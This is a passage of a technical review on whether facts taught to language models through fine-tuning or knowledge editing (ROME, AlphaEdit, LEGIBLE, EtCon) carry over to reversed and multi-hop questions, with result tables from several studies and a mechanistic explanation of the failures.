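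High scores on MQuAKE-CF also don't always mean that the model will keep using the new fact. The student trained only on final answers scored 89.0% when it answered at once but 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case, it wrote that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, as it had been taught, then called this fictional and reverted to what it had originally learned. A student also trained on the teacher's reasoning scored 83.0% when it reasoned first.

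The FictBio questions that require two or three new facts give better evidence of spreading, because each training question centres on one fact and is unlikely to teach the combined answers. With written reasoning, the student trained on multi-step questions answered 99.0% of these multi-fact questions correctly, compared with 84.4% for the student trained on direct questions. Without written reasoning, their scores differed by only three of the 32 questions.

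### Spreading by itself or taught one by one

A fact spreads by itself if training a model on statements of that fact changes its answers about consequences it wasn't taught. If the training text states those consequences, the model may have learned each one as a separate fact. A third possibility, between these two, is that practice with some consequences of a fact makes the model better at working out others.

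A test could separate these possibilities as follows.

1. Researchers list consequences of a fact that the model can work out when the fact is in its prompt, and divide them at random into two halves.
2. They create one set of varied documents that state only the fact, and another set of the same size and variety that also states the first half of the consequences.
3. They check both sets for the second half, in any wording, and remove documents that give those answers away.
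4. They train a separate copy of the model on each set and test both copies on all the consequences. For comparison, they edit one copy with the fact alone and another with the fact and the first half of the consequences.

In the cake example, the second half might include a question about whether it is safe to line the tin with baking paper that burns at 425°F. The answer is yes if the cake bakes at 350°F and no if it bakes at 450°F, so the model can't get credit just by mentioning the new temperature.

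The table shows invented scores for each possibility. In all three cases, the model's answers fit the false fact on 10% of the questions before training, and on 60% with the fact in its prompt.

| Training documents and questions | Spreads by itself | Spreads after practice | Taught one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact only, tested on the second half | 45% | 12% | 12% |
| Fact and first half, tested on the first half | 90% | 90% | 90% |
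| Fact and first half, tested on the second half | 47% | 45% | 12% |

A test that asks only about the first half can't distinguish these possibilities, because the score is 90% in every case. Slocum and colleagues' paraphrase condition is closest to the first row, and its weak results on indirect use are evidence against facts readily spreading by themselves. But the paraphrases were less varied than the full document set, and the description they repeated already contained some implications. The FictBio questions about several new facts are closer to the last row, and the gain on them is some evidence for spreading after practice, though there were very few questions.

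## Do facts learned in ordinary training show the same limits?

Language models also have trouble combining facts from their original training (pretraining). Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) found in *ImplicitHop* that three large open models correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions without written reasoning, although they could state each fact on its own. Models tend to do much worse with two facts learned in separate fine-tuning examples, and may not combine them at all.

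The storage explanation predicts that pretrained facts will often fail to combine, and that no method of adding facts will avoid the problem, because every method stores them in the same kind of network. Pretrained facts score better, which seems to favour the writing explanation. But pretraining may also provide something that a short lesson lacks, such as practice in combining a fact with others. Experiments on small networks suggest that this practice matters a great deal.

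### Learning a fact in one direction

Reversing a statement is one of the simplest inferences. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. The name always came first for 30 of the facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in the same order. A further set of facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

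| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. On reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. The researchers repeated this comparison with four sizes of GPT-3, three times each, and never found a significant difference. More training data and different training settings didn't help either. Yet models can reverse a statement of this kind when it is in the prompt. (Training on generated reversals helps, as Lampinen and colleagues found, but then the model no longer has to make the inference.)

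Berglund and colleagues also tested for the problem in facts learned in pretraining. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. They then asked the reverse question for each of the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" (Tom Cruise). GPT-4 named the child in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

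The researchers call this evidence tentative. They didn't know whether GPT-4's training text named the parent or the child first, and its developers may have trained it to avoid answering questions about private individuals. But the original Llama models had no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The reversal curse is unlikely to be just a side effect of fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues cite two other studies that support this. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on synthetic text and found that the models completely failed to reverse facts. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output, and found that examples in the same order as the test had far more influence than reversed ones.

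A model that can't produce a fact in reverse may still be able to use it. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trained chat models on the same invented celebrities, then compared their answers to open questions with their answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with open answers scored by word overlap.

| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
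|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Name | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Description | 86.1% | 31.4% |

After training with the name first, the model could almost never produce a name from a description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. The list gave it the names, from which it could recall each person's description in the order it had learned. After training with the description first, the list was almost no help. Lin and colleagues found a likely reason when they asked models to write down a relevant fact before answering. The models began that fact with a name in at least 70% of cases, whichever order they had learned. The reversal curse is therefore at least partly a retrieval problem, in which the weights contain the fact but the model can recall it only by starting from the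 part that came first in training.

### Combining two invented facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* also used invented facts, but tested whether models could chain them. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

The researchers wrote 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could practise answering it. For the other 243, the models learned only the two separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. The test used two-hop questions about these 243 pairs.

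Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o could all recall the separate facts, and they answered many of the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four performed at chance. Llama and Qwen assigned the right answer no higher probability than a random answer from another question.

| First fact | Second fact | Two-hop accuracy without written reasoning |
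|---|---|---|
| Invented, learned by fine-tuning | Invented, learned in a separate document | About 0%, no better than chance |
| Invented, learned by fine-tuning | Invented, learned in the same document | Above chance |
| Invented, in the prompt | Invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| Invented, learned by fine-tuning | Real, learned in pretraining | About 20% |

The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because when "Showing" follows "Russ" in a training document, the model can learn to link the two directly and ignore Hay. Accuracy also fell back to chance when the researchers put facts about ten other couples between the two statements, although the model still gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than a random one.

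The last row is better evidence, because the invented person and the final answer can't have appeared together in any training text. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B roughly 20 new facts at a time, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as when Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language was released. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, such as Scala's release date. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have scored roughly 65%, but it scored 20%, a little under a third of that.

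The researchers also tried two ways of helping models combine two invented facts. In one experiment, they trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, because a model has to find the bridge entity before it reaches the layers that hold the second fact. In the other, they trained a middle layer to represent the bridge entity at the point where the question described it. The model learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones. Accuracy stayed at chance in both experiments.

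### Why the second fact needs practice

Results from small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch suggest why the invented pairs failed. The researchers made up 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts, so the other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

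The model eventually answered questions about new combinations of the practised facts perfectly. It also answered over 80% of questions correctly when only the second fact was practised. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed close to zero, however familiar the first one was.

The experiments with invented people fit this pattern. The fine-tuned models had never used Hay's birthplace as the second hop of a two-hop question, but pretraining could have given Llama many chances to use facts about Scala after an indirect mention of the language. This is a plausible explanation for the 20% result, though the researchers didn't check whether the pretraining text contained such examples. He and colleagues' edits to GPT-J also fit the pattern, since a changed fact was much less useful as the second hop than as the first.

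Zhang and colleagues looked for where the process fails by using patching, which means replacing one of a network's internal vectors with another and seeing whether the answer changes.

1. They gave the network a two-hop question from its training data and found the vector that represented the bridge entity. It was the output of layer 5 at the first relation in the question.
2. They gave the network a different single fact that led to the same entity, and copied the vector from the same position.
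3. They put the copied vector into the two-hop question and checked whether the network still gave the right answer.

In ordinary language, this would be like replacing the vector for "the country that Adam Jacobson was born in" with the one for "the country whose capital is Washington". If the model still answers "dollar", the two phrases must produce representations of the United States that are similar enough for the second hop to work.

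Early in training, the swap usually failed, so the network was representing the same entity differently in different contexts. The swap began to work with vectors from practised facts at about the same time as the network learned to answer new combinations of those facts. Later, it also worked with vectors from unpractised facts, just as the network learned to use those facts as first hops. Replacing the vector with random noise reduced accuracy, which confirmed that the network was using the vector.

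An unpractised fact can therefore lead the network to a usable bridge entity, but the failure occurs in the second hop. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the top three layers from drawing information from the entity in a single-fact question, accuracy hardly changed, because the lower layers had already retrieved the answer. When they did the same with the bridge entity in a two-hop question, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Learning a fact on its own had evidently not trained the upper layers to retrieve it.

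### Using the same layers twice

Zhang and colleagues' main fix was to make the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. This looped network in effect passes each question through the same layers twice, so what it learns for the first lookup is also available for the second.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
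| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near 0% | 84% |

Sharing weights also made the network represent an entity similarly at different layers. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and its vector at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81. Written reasoning has a similar effect, because the model outputs the bridge entity and then processes it from the first layer onwards.

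On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, looped networks scored 74% to 79% when only the second fact was unpractised, and 62% to 66% when both were. These networks were trained for the purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that looping would help a large model that has already been trained. The networks also practised on many other two-hop questions. Looping let them apply that skill to new facts, but they still had to learn it.

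In another experiment, the researchers kept the standard design but trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, giving those layers the internal vectors for each entity and relation instead of words. Accuracy improved substantially, even though the network still saw no two-hop questions about those facts. This supports the storage account of what went wrong and shows that writing a fact into the right layers can fix the problem without a new network design.

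Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, reached a similar conclusion by estimating how much information small transformers had stored. They trained the models on facts about invented people, each with 17 relations to other people, such as "mother" and "boss". With 1,000 people, there are 17,000 facts. Each takes about 10 bits to store, because it identifies one of 1,000 people (2¹⁰ is close to 1,000).

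- If a network could use one copy of the facts for both hops, it would need about 170,000 bits.
- With separate copies for the first and second hops, it would need about 340,000 bits.
- If it memorised the answer to every two-hop question, it would need about 2.9 million bits, because there are 17 × 17 × 1,000 questions.

Earlier work had found that transformers can store about 2 bits per weight. Assuming that capacity, the results best fit networks storing two copies of each fact when they answered immediately, and one copy when they wrote out the steps. The estimate is rough, since the networks stored only about 1.6 bits per weight in a simple recall test. In a direct search of the networks' internal vectors, the bridge entity was also no easier to find in networks that could combine facts than in those that had memorised answers.

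Tests on new questions also supported the two-copy account. Without written steps, Johnston and colleagues' networks never successfully used a fact as either hop if it had appeared only in single-fact questions. Zhang and colleagues' network eventually learned to use such facts as first hops. Johnston and colleagues' networks were smaller and had little spare capacity, which may explain the difference. If large models also keep two copies of a fact, an edit could change one copy and leave the other unchanged.

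### What large models do with pretrained facts

Measuring how well large models combine pretrained facts is harder, because a correct answer doesn't prove that they combined anything. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States. Her name may often appear near that country's in the model's training text, or the model may guess a country that is common in that text.

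Researchers have tried several ways to exclude such shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues leave out questions if the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in the training text. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the researchers remove either the first entity or the first relation from each question, and discard the question if the model still answers correctly. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three without direct shortcuts.

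Detkov and colleagues build their questions from chains of facts in Wikidata. They discard a chain if Wikidata directly links any two of its non-adjacent entities, or if an entity appears in the name of an earlier one. They also test a model only on chains whose individual facts it can recall. These rules exclude many shortcuts but not all, since two entities can appear together in training text without being linked in Wikidata.

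The researchers tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning turned off. When the facts were in the prompt, with invented names and 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. From memory, they scored 37% to 64%. For chains of four or more facts, accuracy from memory was at most 12%. These models had not been edited or fine-tuned on the facts, so their errors can't be explained by a later method storing the facts poorly.

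Some of the difficulty remains, though, even when the facts are in the prompt and the models don't have to recall them. With six facts given under invented names, the best model scored only 29%. In another test, the prompt described a network of 50 to 60 points and the links between them. The three models could almost always name a point next to the starting point, but they named one exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other open models showed the same pattern.

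Smaller models can struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. Guessing would give the right year a third of the time. The 8-billion-weight transformers scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. None of these models had gone through the training that usually follows pretraining. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, which fits the evidence from small networks that models need practice to combine facts.

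The strongest models may do better than the open ones that Detkov and colleagues tested. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions about pretrained facts falls within the open models' range, but it comes from a different set of questions. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models can reliably track data over five or six hops without written reasoning, so their accuracy may fall less steeply on long chains.

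### Facts that pretraining tied together

Pretraining may also affect how far a later edit spreads. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied five editing methods to GPT-J, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. For each edit, they measured how strongly pretraining had linked related facts in the model's weights, so that those facts tended to change together. With most of the methods, edits spread further to related facts when these links were stronger.

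This finding fits the idea that how far an edit spreads depends on how the model learned the surrounding facts, as well as on how the edit writes the new one. But it is a correlation, because Huang and colleagues compared existing ties between facts and didn't change them to test the effect. Closely tied facts may also be more familiar or more similar in meaning, and either could make an edit spread further.

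Stronger ties were more weakly associated with damage to facts that should have stayed the same. On average across the five methods, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but also disrupted 64.7% of those that should not have.

### How much can storage explain?

In the strongest version of the storage explanation, a model may store a fact in a form that works for one kind of question and need further training to use it in another. This would explain why models fail to use taught facts in reverse or as the second hop of an inference, and why writing out the steps often helps. It could also explain much of the advantage of pretrained facts, which may have appeared in many combinations during pretraining.

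It doesn't explain why different ways of teaching the same facts give such different results. In the study that taught Qwen3 32B with background stories, the distilled model was much better than the fine-tuned one at combining several new facts, though both recalled the facts almost perfectly. Writing out the steps barely helped the fine-tuned model, although it should have removed the need to look up a second fact silently. The two models had the same architecture and neither had trained on multi-hop questions about the new facts, so at least part of the difference must come from how training stored the facts.

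A fairer comparison of pretrained and taught facts would match them for how much practice the model had combining them with other facts. Researchers could train a model from scratch on text they control, make sure that some facts never appear combined with others, and later teach the model similar facts by fine-tuning or editing. If the model failed two-hop questions equally often for both groups, lack of practice would be enough to explain the failures. If it still combined the pretrained facts more easily, the difference would have to come from how the facts were taught.

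## Does writing the fact differently restore the inference?

If the writing explanation is right, writing a fact differently should restore the inference. Shi found that this largely works when the second step relies on something the model learned in pretraining. Changing how fine-tuning represents the new fact raised accuracy from 30% to between 62% and 71% on questions that use the fact as a step. The evidence that this works is much weaker when both facts are new. Two other repairs, repeated ROME edits and a round of reinforcement learning after an edit, mostly make the model better at producing the taught fact itself.

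### When the new object is only a step

Shi separates MQuAKE's two-hop questions by the role of the newly taught object. In some, the object is the answer, as in the question about where the founder of Harlow Tools was born. In others, called bridge questions here, it is only a step towards the answer, as in the question about the currency of Adam Jacobson's native country.

The tests used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, with a separate LoRA adapter for each case. Fine-tuning on a statement of the new fact and six paraphrases gave 81% to 89% accuracy when the new object was the answer. Accuracy was 30% on all three models for 213 bridge questions, which require combining the new fact with a second fact about the new object. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time and got 86% to 91% of the second facts right. Before the edits, they answered 51% to 54% of the same bridge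 questions correctly with the original facts. Missing knowledge and a general difficulty with chaining facts therefore can't explain the whole shortfall.

The errors took two forms. After learning that gelato came from Portugal, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 still named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. After learning that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country. In the first case the model used the old bridge entity, and in the second it gave the new one as its answer.

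An overall score can hide this weakness, because the new object was the answer in 241 of the 300 two-hop cases for Qwen2.5. This may explain a disagreement over *CaKE* (2025), a method that adds generated practice text showing the new fact in use. In its own tests, *CaKE* improved results wherever the edited fact fell in the chain, and it produced a stronger signal for the bridge entity than AlphaEdit or MEMIT. In Shi's tests, it did better than fine-tuning overall but about the same on bridge questions. The signal measures how strongly an internal vector favours the entity's name as output, but later layers may not be able to use that vector to look up another fact.

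### Inserting the bridge entity by hand

Activation patching, the vector swap that Zhang and colleagues used on small networks, can test whether the second step still works. Shi's procedure for the gelato question is as follows.

1. Run the original model on "This is about Portugal" and save the vector at the last token of "Portugal" in a chosen layer.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on "The capital of the country where gelato originated is". When it reaches the same layer, replace the vector at the end of the description of the country with the saved one.
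3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the model answers "Lisbon".

The patch supplies the bridge entity, but the model still has to retrieve that entity's capital itself. On Qwen2.5, patching raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% across the fine-tuned model and the other baselines. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy, so the gain depends on inserting the right entity.

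Shi's conclusion that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong is slightly too strong. The same patch gave 68% in the unedited Qwen2.5, 13 to 14 points more than in the baselines. On Llama 3, it gave 57% in the unedited model and 35% to 45% in the baselines. Most of the mechanism for the second hop survives the teaching, but some of it seems to work less well afterwards.

The choice of layer also matters. In tests on the original models, inserting the entity helped in the early to middle layers but failed in late ones. The models kept using the bridge for some layers past the point where insertion helped. When Shi stopped later tokens from drawing information from the bridge, Qwen2.5 kept 86% of its correct answers if the block began at layer 22 of 28, and 99% if it began at layer 24.

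A patch also overwrites everything the model has already computed at that point. It can show that a vector is enough to restore an answer, but not which weights failed to produce that vector. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by swapping weights instead. They taught four models about invented films, then ran each with its fine-tuned weights at some tokens and its original weights at the others.

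Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the final token before the answer recovered nearly all of the model's recall, while using them at all the other tokens recovered almost none. In some cases the final token alone was enough, and the model then retrieved the fact partly in the feed-forward parts of its last layers. A fact retrieved that late can complete a sentence, but hardly any layers remain to look up a second fact. The study measured only recall, but it supports Shi's claim that fine-tuning writes much of a new fact near the output.

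### Training the bridge to match the entity

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, makes a similar correction in the weights. It adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

Here d is a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and h(d) is the vector at the end of d in the model being trained. The target, e(o), is the original model's vector for the new object, Latvia, in the sentence "This is about Latvia". Both vectors come from the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge (layer 24 in Qwen2.5). If e(o) were (3,4) and h(d) were (3,1), the loss would be 9/25, or 0.36.

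A second term, L_keep, penalises changes to the same vectors for three other subjects, so that other people's citizenships stay as they were. The full loss is

L = L_LM + 3(L_read + L_keep)

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss on the fact and its paraphrases. The model writes the descriptions itself, and the training includes no multi-hop questions.

| Bridge questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
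|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| *CaKE* | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

These scores are fairly generous, since an answer counts if the right name appears anywhere in the output for either of two phrasings. All the scores fall under a stricter rule that rejects outputs that also name the bridge or the old answer, but LEGIBLE still leads. It scores between 45% and 53%, compared with 11% to 21% for fine-tuning and 30% to 37% for the untouched models with their original facts. LEGIBLE also beat fine-tuning on a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, by 78% to 38%.

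The result depends heavily on the target vector. Shi kept everything else the same and changed the target to the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, which gave only 22% to 23%. The vector that represents the name as an input word gave 25% to 27%. Even the vector that the model itself produces at the bridge when the new fact is in its prompt gave only 25% to 32%. A model that can use a fact from its prompt may not represent it at the position where LEGIBLE writes it.

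### AlphaEdit and fine-tuning at the bridge

Shi's appendices contain the closest comparison of how fine-tuning and editing affect the bridge. In Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit moved the bridge much further towards the new entity than fine-tuning did, even though AlphaEdit was not designed to correct it.

| Measure | Fine-tuning | AlphaEdit | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge questions answered correctly | 30% | 53% | 71% |
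| Bridge vector closer to the new entity than to the old one, layer 24 | 37% | 71% | 100% |
| All two-hop cases answered correctly | 71% | 19% | 83% |
| Facts with the same relation but other subjects preserved | 42% | 98% | 66% |

Before any edit, the bridge was already closer to the new entity in 23% of the questions, so fine-tuning added few questions to that group. At layer 24, fine-tuning even increased the median distance to the new entity (measured the same way as L_read) from 0.70 to 0.79, while LEGIBLE reduced it to 0.16.

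Shi attributes AlphaEdit's success to writing the new fact into early feed-forward layers at the subject's name, where the model keeps its own facts. Later layers can then process the new fact much as they would an old one. Across 18 versions of the training methods on Qwen2.5, accuracy on bridge questions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often the bridge resembled the new entity. The correlation could have other causes, but the patching results make a causal link more likely.

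AlphaEdit scored only 19% across all two-hop cases because in most of them the first fact was not the only one that might have changed. When only the first fact had changed, the question named the edited subject, and AlphaEdit scored between 30% and 58% on the three models. When only the second fact had changed, the question described the edited subject without naming it, and AlphaEdit scored between 6% and 12%, which fits the key-value account. Fine-tuning did better when only the second fact had changed than when only the first had.

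Each family therefore does better on one kind of question, and the mix of questions in a benchmark can determine which looks better overall. The comparison also covers only one case at a time. In *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B recalled none of the new facts on two of the three main test sets after 1,000 successive AlphaEdit edits.

### Writing the same fact at several depths

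Another possibility is the timing problem, in which an edit stores the fact in a layer too early or too late to combine with the other hop. He and colleagues tested this by making the same ROME edit separately in several layers of GPT-J, then combining the edited layers in one model. In the table, specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the model still prefers the original answer.

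| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

The single-layer results support the timing account, though late edits also taught the fact less reliably. For first-hop edits, accuracy on direct questions about the new fact fell from 92.5% at layer 5 to 31.7% at layer 20. Two-hop accuracy fell proportionally more, from about 31% of direct accuracy to 10%, so late edits were harder to use as a first step even after allowing for poorer recall.

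The average gain of 15.5 points from six edits is weaker evidence of better inference. It came entirely from second-hop edits, where the answer is the newly written object. On questions that used the new object as a bridge, accuracy fell by 5 points. Specificity fell to 17.0%, so the edited model often preferred the new object for subjects that the edit should not have affected. This preference may also explain some of the rise to 39.8%.

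He and colleagues also found that the edited model often gave the bridge entity as its final answer. They removed that entity from the possible answers and counted the correct answers that appeared only after its removal. These made up 3.2% of all correct answers in the unedited model, 29.8% after one edit at layer 5 and 55.8% after six edits. Writing the fact repeatedly strengthened its signal, which made it harder for the model to move on to the second step.

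### Consolidating an edit through practice

Li and colleagues argue that an edit can store a fact without making the model state it in ordinary use. Their method first fine-tunes feed-forward weights in five layers, limiting how far each update can raise a token's probability. The training text is the model's own written reasoning with the new answer substituted at the end. A consolidation stage then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score depends mainly on whether the answer is correct.

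| MQuAKE, after 1,000 successive edits | Direct questions about the new facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 19.1% | 2.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4% | 13.9% |
| *EtCon* | 54.1% | 24.2% |

The improvement from 2.7% to 24.2% is large, but recall also nearly tripled. AlphaEdit's two-hop score was a larger fraction of its recall score than *EtCon*'s was. The researchers also told the models to reason step by step, so the test doesn't measure whether they can combine facts without writing out the steps.

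Another of their tests suggests that consolidation helps recall much more than inference. On zsRE, *EtCon* raised Llama 3's recall to 73.5%, compared with 16.6% for fine-tuning one layer. On questions that required reasoning with the edited facts, the scores were only 26.2% and 18.8%. The consolidation stage used only direct questions about the new facts, and Li and colleagues suggest adding multi-hop questions. That would probably help, but the model would then be practicing inference as well as learning to express the fact differently.

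### When the second fact is also new

Shi's main result depends on a second fact that the model learned in pretraining. Once the bridge represents Portugal, the model can use what it already knows about the country. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* supports this account. In that study, models trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" could answer that people in his city speak Japanese. The researchers attribute this to parts of the network that had learned during pretraining to process such facts.

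Those parts may not help with a second fact the model has just learned. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), transformers that had learned to chain facts could immediately use a new fact as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, they failed even though they had found the correct bridge entity. They needed either much longer training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

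This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that learning a single fact does not train a network's upper layers to retrieve it. For such a fact, a linear formula could predict the final layer's vector almost perfectly from the layer 5 vector.

The way the facts were written into the model could more easily explain the failure with two invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The paper suggests that a representation suited to producing the bridge entity's name might be unsuitable for looking up another fact, which is close to Shi's argument. But its training used the entity's output word and input word as targets for the bridge. Shi tried the same targets on the paper's easier test, where the second fact is real. Llama 3 scored 16% to 22% with them and 49% with LEGIBLE, compared with 67% when the question named the bridge entity. The earlier attempt may therefore have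 failed partly because it used the wrong targets, but the 49% still depends on second facts the model already knew.

Some of Shi's MQuAKE cases change both facts, and LEGIBLE scored at least 85% on them. But the answer in those cases is the newly written object, so a model can answer correctly by repeating a word it was trained on.

In a more relevant study, *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models pairs of biomedical facts that the models mostly didn't know, such as which gene embryos express and which drug targets that gene. Qwen2.5 7B recalled 99.6% of the single facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that required combining a pair.

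The researchers then copied the model's vector for the first entity from one layer to another within the same question. This raised accuracy to 50.4%, while copying a vector from an unrelated fact gave 19.4%. Copying from an early or late layer to a middle one worked best. This suggests that a model can sometimes use two new facts together once the information reaches the right layer. But 50.4% is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the layers by checking which ones produced correct answers. The genes and drugs are also real, so the model may already have had useful representations of them.

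Dai and colleagues turned this finding into a training method that pulls the first entity's middle-layer vector towards its later-layer one. The method nearly doubled accuracy on combined questions for two smaller Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20% for two small Llama models. On Shi's bridge questions, where only the first fact was new, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models tested. It also damaged many unrelated answers. So a method that helps with one kind of two-hop question may not help with another.

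### Is a loss on the bridge training for the test?

LEGIBLE trains the model on phrases such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", which two-hop questions often use to describe the bridge entity. This supervises the intermediate step that these questions need, so a high score doesn't show that the inference followed from learning the fact alone. However, LEGIBLE does not train on the second step or its answer, whereas PropMEND trains on inferences.

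The gain extends beyond the trained phrases. Those phrases appeared word for word in only 53 to 65 of the 213 questions, depending on the model, and LEGIBLE scored 62% to 69% on the rest. The answer appeared somewhere in the training text for 31 questions. Excluding those questions, LEGIBLE still scored 57% to 66%, compared with 20% to 22% for fine-tuning.

Shi also tested whether one correction helps with several different second steps. Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5 on true facts it could already recall, adding no new information, then tested the model on other facts about the bridge entity, using relations and descriptions that had not appeared in training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The loss evidently made the bridge entity more useful in general, rather than just teaching a set of answers.

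LEGIBLE requires someone to identify the subject, relation and object in advance, and it covers only questions that reach the object through that relation. On Controlled RippleEdit, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 8% to 34%. A much smaller Qwen model did far better in Liu and colleagues' original test with the text in its prompt, so a large part of the inference was probably still missing.

The experiment on known facts also makes the writing and storage explanations harder to separate. If rewriting a pretrained fact makes it easier to combine with others, then pretraining must sometimes store facts in a poor form too. For books whose authors Qwen2.5 could name, Shi checked whether the author's name was among the ten words that an internal vector most favoured. It was for 78% of the books at the end of "[title] was written by", but for at most 0.1% at the end of "The person who wrote [title]"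 in layers 8 to 26. Inserting the author's representation there raised two-hop accuracy from 27% to 39%. However, rewriting some facts did not teach the model to store others better. After Shi rewrote 120 facts with the same relation, accuracy on questions that used other facts with that relation rose only from 54% to 56%.
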